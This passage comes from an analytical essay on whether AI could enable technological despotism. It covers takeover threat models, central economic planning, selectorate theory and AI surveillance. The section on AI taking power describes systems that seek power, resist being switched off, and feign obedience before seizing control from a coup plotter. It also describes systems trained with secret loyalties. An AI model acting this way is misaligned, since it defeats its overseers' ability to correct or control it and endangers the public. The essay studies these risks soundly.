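Later events also left development in private hands. The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that it would pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI. The attorney general said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that the administration had invited the heads of Google, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss a self-regulation accord that AI companies had signed in September. The companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether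 they were complying.

This gives the country's intelligence chief a coordinating role, reporting directly to the president, but it doesn't put AI development under one command. The force's stated purpose could also justify going further. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reprints Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high." An administration that believed this and saw China catching up might decide to merge the American developers after all.

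The December meeting also suggests that no single company had left the others behind, although evidence on the size of the gap is poor. In April 2025 Forethought counted three companies that had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, so a company's lead could be much larger than its published results imply. Rivals a few months behind are a good safeguard while progress is steady, but they would be a weak one if AI research sped up tenfold.

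### An AI system that takes power for itself

A coup leader and a governing board both need AI that does what they want. If alignment fails, the central authority could be a system that nobody chose. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out conditions under which an AI system might cause a catastrophe on its own. The system would have to be capable and good at strategy, persist over time, have access to the outside world and act without close supervision, and the safeguards around it would have to be weak.

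An AI system would not need hatred or consciousness to take control. If it pursues a long-term objective, more resources and freedom of action may help it, and being switched off would prevent it from finishing. It could therefore gain from taking control even if its objective had nothing to do with power. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this argument is conditional and that capable AI need not seek power. If Bales is right in guessing that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, the most radical takeovers would probably never begin.

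Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap, G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>, between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens when AI capabilities grow faster than that capacity. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is less precise than it looks. The gap may also widen and still leave an adequate safety margin, or stay the same for years at a level that is already dangerous. The formula is useful for organising questions, but nobody can use it to calculate the probability of a takeover.

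This route depends most on a lasting conflict between the system's goals and people's that goes unnoticed until the system has a great deal of access. People control much of that access, since they decide which tools an AI agent can use, how long it runs and whether it has access to money or weapons. The physical bottlenecks that would slow a human plotter would also slow an AI system, and other developers' AI systems might detect or oppose it. Here too, competition also adds to the risk, because a developer that fears its rivals has a reason to grant access before it has finished checking the system.

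Many disasters on this route would not produce a despot. An AI system that killed everyone would have no human subjects, and several misaligned systems with incompatible goals might fight one another. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation. Only permanent disempowerment resembles technological despotism, and only if a single system, or several acting as one, gained control.

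A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Forethought's coup report describes a plotter who relies on AI that only seems obedient. The coup succeeds, and the AI systems later seize power from the plotter. Filan suggested to Davidson on AXRP that this danger might deter people. He argued that a chief executive who had built AI with a secret loyalty ought to wonder whether it was also hiding something from him, and that even a 5 per cent chance of this should trouble someone with such a comfortable life. Davidson was unconvinced, replying that companies may already be willing to release AI at that level of risk, and that training a system to serve its owner secretly would not obviously make it more likely to betray him. But he granted that a plotter would have to push AI into the army faster than rivals did, and that a company with serious worries about alignment would hesitate to do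 so. He put the chances of an AI takeover and of a coup at about 10 per cent each.

### Handing over decisions by consent

People might also give up power because they expect a machine, or a leader with machines, to govern better. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which AI systems first take over important decisions, human influence then wears away, and people finally lose the practical means of restoring it. They insist that delegation alone does not lead to this result. Humans may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. One authority could gain command by consent only if all of these protections failed.

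Albania has provided the most literal example so far of an AI holding office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, and promised that it would free government contracts from corruption. The appeal is easy to understand in a country where many people distrust officials, and the appointment shows that an elected politician saw an advantage in presenting a machine as an honest one. But Rama could withdraw the title he had given Diella, so the case offers little evidence of whether Albanians would accept an AI official that they could not dismiss.

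There is some survey evidence that many people would accept concentrated power. Forethought's note on world government cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents thought that a strong leader or the army could govern their country well. In the countries that Forethought considers most likely to join an international AGI project, 31 per cent agreed. These figures suggest that voters may not always defend the limits on their rulers. But the respondents were judging human leaders and soldiers, not AI, and some may have pictured a leader whom they could later vote out. The survey is therefore better evidence of potential support for a popular human ruler who uses AI to govern without restraint than of support for an AI ruler.

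Voters can also consent to a leader's rule and later lose the power to withdraw that consent. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, as Davidson recounts on AXRP, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Its leaders did not need AI to bring about this change. Forethought's coup report describes a hypothetical head of state who has exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in persuasion, law and political strategy. He wins landslide elections, uses the law selectively against his opponents, and dissolves the legislature when it can no longer resist. Voters consent at nearly every stage of this scenario, yet it ends in an executive coup.

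If thousands of offices and firms willingly handed decisions to different AI systems from competing suppliers, people might lose a great deal of influence without any one authority gaining it. The danger of one authority gaining command is greater when most of a government relies on the same system, because whoever controls it can give every official who uses it the same advice at the same moment. Officials could create this dependence through a series of sensible purchases, choosing the best available product each time. An office can reverse its decision if it has kept a second supplier and some staff who can still do the work. Without either, it may have no practical way to stop using its AI, even if it has the legal right to.

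## Whether a centre could know enough to direct everyone

An authority that has gained command still has to decide what everyone should do. Economists have argued for a century about whether one authority could do this well for a whole economy. Their debate was about socialism, but any ruler who tried to direct everyone would face the same difficulties. The authority has to compute a plan and collect the knowledge that goes into it, much of which people have never put into words. It also needs true reports from people who fear the consequences of what they report or stand to gain from it. AI helps much more with some of these tasks than with others, so progress in computing a plan may bring no progress in getting officials to tell the truth.

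### Calculating the plan

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a socialist state could not work out what its machines and materials were worth. He thought it could value consumer goods, because people who received coupons for cigars and cigarettes would trade them. If one cigar fetched five cigarettes, the administration would learn that it was wrong to count a cigar as three cigarettes. But the state would own every mine and turbine and never sell them, so they would have no prices.

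Mises's example is a choice between using a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Both projects have many long stages and use labour and materials that could go elsewhere. A private firm can add up the costs in money, and if it could not make a profit, it learns that other people have better uses for the same materials. A state without prices has no common unit for adding up the costs. Mises conceded that money leaves some things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil, but he thought people could weigh those directly.

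Other economists replied that prices do not have to come from sales. A planner who knew what people wanted, and how each good could be made, could write an equation setting supply equal to demand for each good, then solve the equations together. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a socialist state could find the solution by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over. By 1967 he thought trial and error was unnecessary, because an electronic computer would solve the equations "in less than a second".

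Rough arithmetic suggests that he was too optimistic about the time but largely right about the principle. The standard method for solving n linear equations takes about ⅔n³ steps, or about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> for a million goods. A computer performing 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second would finish in about 11 minutes. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites that speed as one estimate of the human brain's power and notes that supercomputers can now exceed it.

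However, a useful plan must also distinguish goods by place and date, because coal in a port in June will not heat an inland town in January. A billion such entries would take the same computer about 21,000 years. Planners could cut this time enormously, since most goods need only a few others as inputs and equations of that kind can be solved by much faster methods. They would also have to handle decisions that are not linear, such as whether to build a steelworks, and would probably settle for a good approximation, as firms do. Lange himself granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. Still, computation is the difficulty that technology has come closest to removing.

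### Knowledge that stays where it is

Somebody has to supply the numbers for Lange's equations. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts a planner would need are never "given" to a single mind. He accepted that a panel of experts could gather the best scientific knowledge, but he was more concerned with what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts may be very valuable but lose all their value within a week.

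Hayek thought that statistics could not carry such knowledge to a central authority. Statistics combine things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. He concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

But the man on the spot does not know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. In either case the price of tin rises, so its users economise on it and turn to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, and hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarce.

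Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, distinguishes economic data, such as incomes and credit scores, from economic knowledge, which he describes as situated and tacit. Situated knowledge belongs to particular people in a particular context. Tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. It includes preferences a person has never consciously considered and their sense of their own abilities.

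Sensors and AI have done most to weaken Hayek's own examples, which are mainly facts about a particular time and place. A device in a ship's hold could report empty space every minute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's headquarters, with detailed sales data, can now know more than a local shopkeeper about half-empty truck journeys, spare stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Tacit knowledge is harder to collect because people cannot put it into words, even when they want to help.

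Some AI developers agree with Hayek. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage that DBx (2026) reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek, that the company Thinking Machines had cited him in an argument against centralised intelligence. The company described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting", and as the private possession of people who acquired it through their work. DBx added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. This comparison overlooks that AI systems, unlike an abacus, can learn from examples some skills that nobody has managed to write down, so AI has at least some bearing on the problem Hayek raised.

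### When an order works better than a price

Orders can work better than prices even when producers know more than the centre does, though Hayek's argument might suggest otherwise. Martin Weitzman (1974) showed this in *Prices vs. Quantities*. He imagined a planner who wants a firm to produce some good but is unsure of the firm's costs. The planner can order a fixed quantity, or announce a price and let the firm choose how much to make. Either way, the planner must commit before learning the true costs, which the firm knows.

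The advantage of the price over the order, measured as the expected difference in benefits minus costs, is

Advantage of prices = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, and is positive. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit, the value of one more unit, changes with output. It is normally negative, because people value the tenth loaf less than the first.

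Both terms arise because the firm adjusts its output when given a price but not when given an order. If marginal cost turns out higher than the planner expected by an amount e, the firm cuts output by e/C″. Output therefore varies around the planner's target with variance σ²/C″². Each extra unit is worth less than the last, so a surplus never fully makes up for an equal shortage. The resulting loss is B″/2 times that variance, which is the first term. The second term is the saving from producing more when production is cheap and less when it is expensive.

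| σ² | C″ | B″ | Loss from swings | Saving on costs | Advantage of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −5 | −2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | −5 | −0.625 | 0.25 | −0.375 |

When B″ is −1, prices do better than orders by 0.5. When it is −5, orders do better by 1.5, because a shortage does much more harm. Hospital oxygen might be such a case, since patients die when a hospital runs short, and the money saved in an expensive month does not make up for that. In general, prices do better when C″ is larger than the size of B″, and orders do better when C″ is smaller.

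The last two rows show the effect of better information. If AI improved the planner's cost predictions enough to cut σ² from 4 to 1, every figure would fall to a quarter of its size, but the better method in each case would stay the same. With perfect information, prices and orders would do equally well. Better AI would therefore reduce the loss when a central authority chooses the wrong method, but it would not give the authority a general reason to prefer orders.

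Weitzman's comparison is more favourable to central authority than Hayek's argument is. In Weitzman's model, the centre sets any price it uses from its own estimates of the firm's costs and of what the good is worth to people, whereas Hayek's price of tin emerges from trade among people who know their own needs. The centre's errors about the good's worth do not affect the comparison as long as they are unrelated to its errors about costs. A despot could set prices in this way and remain a despot, and the "benefit" in his calculation could be whatever he wanted.

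### Frightened officials and false figures

Even a planner with an excellent computer and a network of informants can fail if the figures are wrong, or if nobody dares to change the plan when they are. The worst example is China's famine of 1959–61, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that peasants kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, if it had been evenly spread. They also found that death rates were higher in rural regions that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years.

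Their explanation is how the state collected grain. It took a larger share from productive regions and based its demands on the expected harvest, without adjusting them when the actual harvest was poor. Suppose two equally populous regions normally produce 100 and 200 units of grain, and the state takes 25 from the first and 125 from the second, leaving each with 75. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the state still takes the same amounts, the first region keeps 55 units and the second only 35, so the more productive region starves first.

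The study is strong evidence that a rigid central plan made the famine much worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of lying, because in this example the rule would cause disaster even if every official reported honestly but too late. Local officials did exaggerate harvests during those years, which would have raised the expected harvest and so the amount the state took.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez looked for exaggeration directly by comparing the economic growth that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with satellite measurements of their lights at night, which governments cannot edit. In more authoritarian countries, the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported output. The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks. Martínez estimated that autocracies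 overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 4 per cent would be reported as 5.4 per cent.

An autocracy might have an unusual economy that produces less light per unit of output. Martínez checked many such differences between countries, but he could not check them all. His figures also concern what governments tell the public, and a ruler might publish a false number while privately keeping an accurate one. But if the exaggeration starts with a provincial official who wants a promotion, the official may be trying to deceive the ruler.

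Martínez's method also suggests how AI could help a despot. A central authority could count trucks, measure crops from orbit and read electricity meters without asking officials. AI agents could then revise the grain quota within a day of a bad harvest, so the rigidity that killed so many people in China looks avoidable, if the authority wants to avoid it. Direct measurement would be less reliable once careers depended on it, since an official judged by night-time lights can leave the lights on. It also reveals little about what people want. A satellite can show that a town has bread, but only the residents know whether they would have preferred something else, and people who fear the ruler have good reason to tell his AI interviewer that they are content.

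### AI that learns what the manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful recent case that AI could move knowledge to the centre. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Everyone first decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, like learning a neighbourhood's tastes. Later they bargain over the proceeds, and a manager who could do well alone gets a larger share. A manager who owns her café and its ovens could leave with them, so she has more reason to learn what her customers like. The model formalises Hayek's argument in the case where she cannot pass on what she knows. The ovens are then useless to headquarters without her, and the business as a whole does better when she owns them.

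The result can change if AI learns what she knows from sales records, cameras and the work of skilled staff. Headquarters can then own the knowledge as well as the ovens, and can coordinate all the cafés at once. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a little more effort, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of that value which a manager could obtain alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to do better if λ > 1 + 3α. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

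λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, if headquarters can follow only 10 of them, central ownership does better when λ is above about 12, which is hard to imagine. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. Central ownership might also do better below these thresholds, since they are sufficient but not necessary.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a long trend towards central control in American retailing as evidence. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies scheduled each shop's dough mixing, baking and handing out of free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

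These examples show that one office can run thousands of shops, which would have surprised many people in 1945, but they are much weaker evidence that one office could run a whole economy. Walmart buys land, trucks and labour at prices that other people help to set, and customers who dislike its ice cream can shop elsewhere. Its headquarters can use those prices to plan and the lost sales to spot its mistakes. A central authority that absorbed all other firms would lose both. This was Mises's original point, and it does not depend on how good the central computer is.

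Direct trials of AI as a manager have been very small. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude make every key decision for a small shop. The model failed to make a profit, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call some of its choices comically bad. They reasonably expect later models to do much better. But even a profitable shop would face the same limitation as Walmart, because it too would operate among market prices.

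In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI could also move knowledge from the centre to local operators. In many franchises, headquarters has the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the local owner follows a manual. AI could give that owner the skills of a head office, so that she no longer needs one. Goldfarb also expects advanced AI to spread quickly, as the internet and mobile phones did. He has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

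Goldfarb's argument is persuasive where many people can get similar AI, which he says will depend partly on competition and regulation. A central authority with exclusive access to the best systems could forbid the outward flow. The model also assumes that headquarters and managers choose together who will own what, and that each can bargain afterwards. A despot would take the ovens whether or not λ was large enough, so the inequality can show when central direction would be productive but cannot predict whether a ruler would impose it.

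### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A centre that collected everything people know would still lack what they have not yet discovered. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that markets create much of the knowledge they use. Its best example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, and most of the company opposed it. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one, which even a perfect record of everyone's preferences in 1978 would not have shown.

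The essay also makes a more ambitious but less convincing claim, that AI will never match a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something, because she has years of experience in her community and something to lose. The essay acknowledges that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once said much the same about drivers, and that self-driving cars now work well. An AI system may not need the bank manager's experience if it can predict loan failures as accurately as she does.

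The Walkman argument would hold even if AI matched every human skill. A central authority could use cheap AI designers to run a great many experiments, but somebody would still have to decide which ideas to try and how to recognise success. If ten independent firms consider a strange product, only one has to accept it, whereas a single authority can stop it with one refusal. The authority could deliberately let people pursue ideas it thinks are foolish, but each such permission would be a small exception to its command.

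Preferences would also change while the planner was measuring them. Lange conceded this in 1967, when he observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets. Current prices were therefore a poor guide to long-term investment. He proposed that planners choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and calculate what each resource was worth for reaching it. The mathematics is sound, but in a technological despotism the central authority would choose the goal, and a computer could find the best way to reach it without anyone having asked whether the population shared it.

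AI might also distort the information a planner relies on. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that people who rely on AI agents to frame their choices could end up with "autocomplete for life". He fears this would inhibit the learning that happens when many people make up their own minds. It would also be a problem for a planner, because if the same system recommended dinner to everyone and then recorded what they ate, it would mostly be measuring its own recommendations.

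AI agents could also make an economy harder to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may multiply the situations a planner has to consider, so the economy could keep growing more complicated as planning improves. If millions of people had agents working for them, those agents could find the loopholes in a new rule within minutes of its announcement. This is a serious obstacle for a government that directs only some of the agents in its territory. It would matter less to an authority that directed all of them, since none would be competing against it, but that authority would first have to get through a period of directing only some.

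### Local decisions without local power

For Hayek, leaving decisions to the man on the spot also meant leaving him some power, because the man had purposes of his own. With AI agents, a despot could delegate decisions without giving up power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a rover on Mars, which has to make many decisions without waiting for Earth because radio signals take minutes to arrive. The rover is still carrying out its operators' mission. A despot could likewise put an AI agent in every factory and let it respond to a broken machine or a late delivery as it saw fit, provided that it was reliably aligned with his goals. He would never need to collect all the local knowledge in one place, because the agents would use it on his behalf where they found it.

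This is probably the best answer to Hayek that a central authority has, but it is only partial. The agents would still need something like prices to coordinate, so that an agent in one factory could tell how badly another factory needed the same tin. They could trade in an internal market, with the despot owning both sides of every exchange, and this could direct tin quite well towards the despot's aims. But Hayek's problem was how to use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and an agent that serves the ruler has no reason to find out those ends.

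A ruler can also reduce what he needs to know by making society simpler. If he allows one kind of bread and gives everyone the same size of flat, he has far fewer quantities to calculate and preferences to discover. His subjects would be poorer and have less of what they wanted, but the plan would be much easier to run. So although the knowledge problem is a strong reason to expect a technological despotism to serve people badly, it is only weak evidence that the regime would collapse.

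## How rulers secure obedience, and what AI changes

A ruler can impose a plan that serves people badly only if enough of them help carry it out, and he has to give them a reason to. Political scientists have studied what rulers have to offer for this help and what happens when they fail to secure it. AI could free a ruler from depending on most of these people, provided the AI obeyed him.

### What loyalty costs

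Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office and uses this to try to explain how they govern. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, describe political systems by the size of two groups. The selectorate contains everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but he depended on a tiny winning coalition of the Republican Guard and his close kinsmen. Bill Clinton, by contrast, needed the support of about 40 per cent of American voters in 1992.

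A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and protection from the law, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as schools and courts. In a large coalition, each person's share of private goods is too small to matter, so the leader does better by spending on public goods. The theory therefore predicts that a despot, who depends on few supporters, will govern badly even if he is no worse a person than a democrat. If he spent the money on good policy, a rival might offer his essential supporters more.

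A simplified case shows why loyalty can be so cheap. Suppose a ruler has revenue R and needs W supporters from a pool of S people. A rival offers to divide the whole revenue among his own W supporters, so each would get R/W. But a supporter who defects cannot be sure that the rival will still need him after winning. If places in the new coalition are a matter of chance, his probability of getting one is W/S, and his expected gain from defecting is (W/S) × (R/W) = R/S. The ruler has to pay each of his W supporters about that much, so loyalty costs him R·W/S in total. With R = 100:

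| Supporters needed (W) | Pool (S) | Defector's chance of a place | Pay per supporter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 0.1 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 5 | 50 |

A ruler choosing from 1,000 candidates spends a fifth of his revenue on loyalty if he needs 200 supporters, and a hundredth if he needs ten. The last row of the table is more like a junta, where the ruler needs 10 of 20 officers. A defector then has an even chance of a place under the rival, so each officer can demand fifty times as much as a supporter chosen from 1,000 candidates. The calculation leaves out public goods and assumes that current supporters can count on keeping their places. It also leaves out prison and execution, which make defection less attractive and loyalty cheaper still.

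Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues infer that a leader who could choose his institutions would hold rigged elections in which everyone can vote. This combines a small winning coalition with a huge pool of replacements for its members. In the Soviet Union, for example, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could easily replace disloyal members. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and become more autocratic when insiders are. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, they argue that whether leaders suppress or appease potential revolutionaries depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

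The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its proponents first claimed. In a 2003 book, they compared countries and reported that coalition size predicted growth, literacy and health better than democracy did. But their measures of coalition size and democracy were highly correlated (about 0.8). Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's method credited coalition size with all the variation that the two measures shared. When they controlled for democracy in the usual way, 33 of the book's 70 results lost statistical significance or changed sign. They also found that the book's estimate of the gap in life expectancy between the largest and smallest coalitions, nearly 13.5 years, was more than four times too large.

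Comparing places within one country avoids some of this difficulty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania’s Economic and Political Performance*, found that districts with smaller winning coalitions received more maize vouchers and road construction, while districts with larger ones got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. This fits the theory, although roads don't fit well as a private good because anyone can drive on them.

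Clarke and Stone mostly question whether coalition size explains good policy. There is better evidence for the simpler premise that a despot needs supporters because he will fall if enough of them abandon him.

### Refusals that brought rulers down

Dictators face threats from the masses they rule and from the elites they rule with (Svolik 2012), and the elites have been more dangerous. Roughly two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data, which run from 1946 to 2008, lost power by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, far more than uprisings or foreign armies did.

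Other counts of coups differ considerably, presumably because researchers define coups differently. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* compares two datasets. In one, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits by leaders between 1945 and 2015. The other records 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Neither dataset can show how many plots rulers prevented by paying the right people in time.

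Ordinary people have also often needed insiders to change sides. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to replace a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They recorded a defection by the security forces only if the forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, such defections more than quadrupled the chances of success.

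This is good evidence that soldiers' obedience matters, but it does not prove that defections caused the victories. Soldiers may change sides because they can see that the regime is already losing. The data also leave out nonviolent campaigns that a government crushed before anybody noticed them, and Stephan and Chenoweth call their causal claims tentative. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns. In the others, civil servants or other civilians may have withdrawn their support, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

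The size of a campaign matters partly because a crowd can change soldiers' minds. Chenoweth told the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, that shifts in loyalty were probably among the most important factors in when campaigns succeed. She cited Serbia in 2000, where security forces changed their allegiance after Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won an election. One reason for such shifts, according to Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a set of notes on Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, is that a movement with many kinds of members is more likely to include people who know someone in the security forces.

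A soldier can disobey without joining the other side. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, consider earlier evidence on defection limited and mixed, partly because researchers had grouped very different acts together. They found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking may be the easiest of these for a ruler to overlook, since a policeman who arrives late and searches badly has not openly refused anything.

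A recent case is Madagascar, where young people began protesting on 25 September 2025 over cuts to water and electricity, and soon turned against corruption and President Andry Rajoelina. In a video on 11 October, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, who led the army unit CAPSAT, urged soldiers and police to refuse to shoot their friends, brothers and sisters for pay. His men then opened the way to a square that gendarmes had blocked. The president left the country the next day, and on 17 October the colonel took the oath as head of state, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025* (2026).

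CAPSAT's refusal brought down Rajoelina in days, but it also gave power to the man who had refused. The unit had also been decisive in the 2009 crisis that first brought Rajoelina to office. A year after his fall, the protest movement had split, and one of its early members regretted not seeking a post from which to influence the transition. *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, an openDemocracy article by one of the researchers behind the data on civil resistance, makes the general point in its title. Soldiers who can refuse an order limit what a ruler can do to the population, even though they have their own interests and may rule no better.

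A ruler can sometimes survive a mutiny by using forces with fewer ties to the country. In August 2026, young soldiers in Niger took comrades hostage at an air base in the capital and fought troops loyal to the junta for about a day. They appeared to be angry about worsening security, including jihadist attacks that had killed many soldiers. The Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reported that loyalist forces put the mutiny down with the help of Russian troops. Foreign soldiers are less likely to have friends among the people they fight, but their own government can still call them home. Machines under the ruler's direct command would have no personal ties to those people, and no other government could withdraw them.

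### An army and a civil service that cannot refuse

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) describes people's ability to refuse orders as an implicit guardrail, because it limits leaders without appearing in any constitution. Employees may decline an unethical task, or carry it out and then tell the press. Fisher believes that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders. That is probably too optimistic, since governments have found people to carry out many violent crackdowns. But rulers who give such orders have always had to wonder whether their soldiers would obey.

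An AI workforce loyal only to the ruler would remove that doubt. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to their leaders by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for systems that follow the law. Its coup report describes three ways this pressure could fail.

Managers at an AI company replace senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to respect ethical limits too, but the managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The system will then carry out legal but unethical orders, such as giving the next generation of AI a secret loyalty.

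Tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robots that replace soldiers in the army. The head of state invokes his position as commander-in-chief, and developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. The robots will therefore sometimes obey illegal orders from him.

In one scenario, a popular president demands that the civil service use AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but he continues, and the courts give way under pressure. The resignations may even help him, because if AI can do the officials' jobs, he can use it to fill their posts instead of having to find other people.

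The scenarios are plausible mainly because they don't require anyone to be planning a coup when the systems are built. Managers want productivity, generals want to keep up with an enemy, and a president wants officials who do what he says. The civil service scenario is the hardest to believe, because the courts would have to allow the change.

Better instructions would help, but it is hard to say exactly what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to human operators. An autonomous system that guarded against coups would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insisted was legal. Officers may reasonably dislike weapons that check whether their orders are legal, especially in a war. A coup plotter could also use AI to write legal justifications that cause the system to obey.

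In a simplified case of selectorate theory, a ruler who replaced 190 of his 200 essential supporters with machines would cut his total payments from 20 to 1. Replacing the last ten would save him almost nothing, but it would make him much safer, because they could conspire to remove him. His subjects would lose leverage, since people who have no part in keeping a ruler in power cannot bring him down by refusing to take part. Forethought adds that a leader could even replace the allies who had helped him seize power.

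A ruler who relies on machines still needs people to repair their computers, update their software and control who may give them orders. If he needs ten engineers for this and only twenty people have the skills, then by the formula he is back in the last row of the table, and each engineer can demand a great deal. Replacing ten generals with ten engineers could therefore make his rule more expensive and no safer. This problem would disappear only if AI could do the engineers' work too.

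### Watching the population

A ruler with loyal enforcers still has to know where to send them. The best evidence on whether AI helps with this comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of the Chinese government's use of facial recognition. It drew on 9,267 instances of political unrest from 2014 to 2020, identified from a database of events, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, its local government bought more facial-recognition AI, and larger purchases were followed by less unrest.

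It is hard to show that the technology reduced unrest, because protests may die down by themselves. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes protest more likely on some days than others. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. Firms that won contracts to supply the technology also benefited. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and its wider use increases the country's capacity for innovation.

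The weather comparison makes the finding fairly persuasive, but places that bought more cameras may also have become stricter in other ways. The count of unrest also depends on news reports, which can miss protests that officials hide. Laursen reports in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that municipal agencies bought the systems and police used them to identify protesters. Human officers still had to decide what to do with the people they identified, so the study shows that AI can make human enforcers more effective, but not that a government could do without them.

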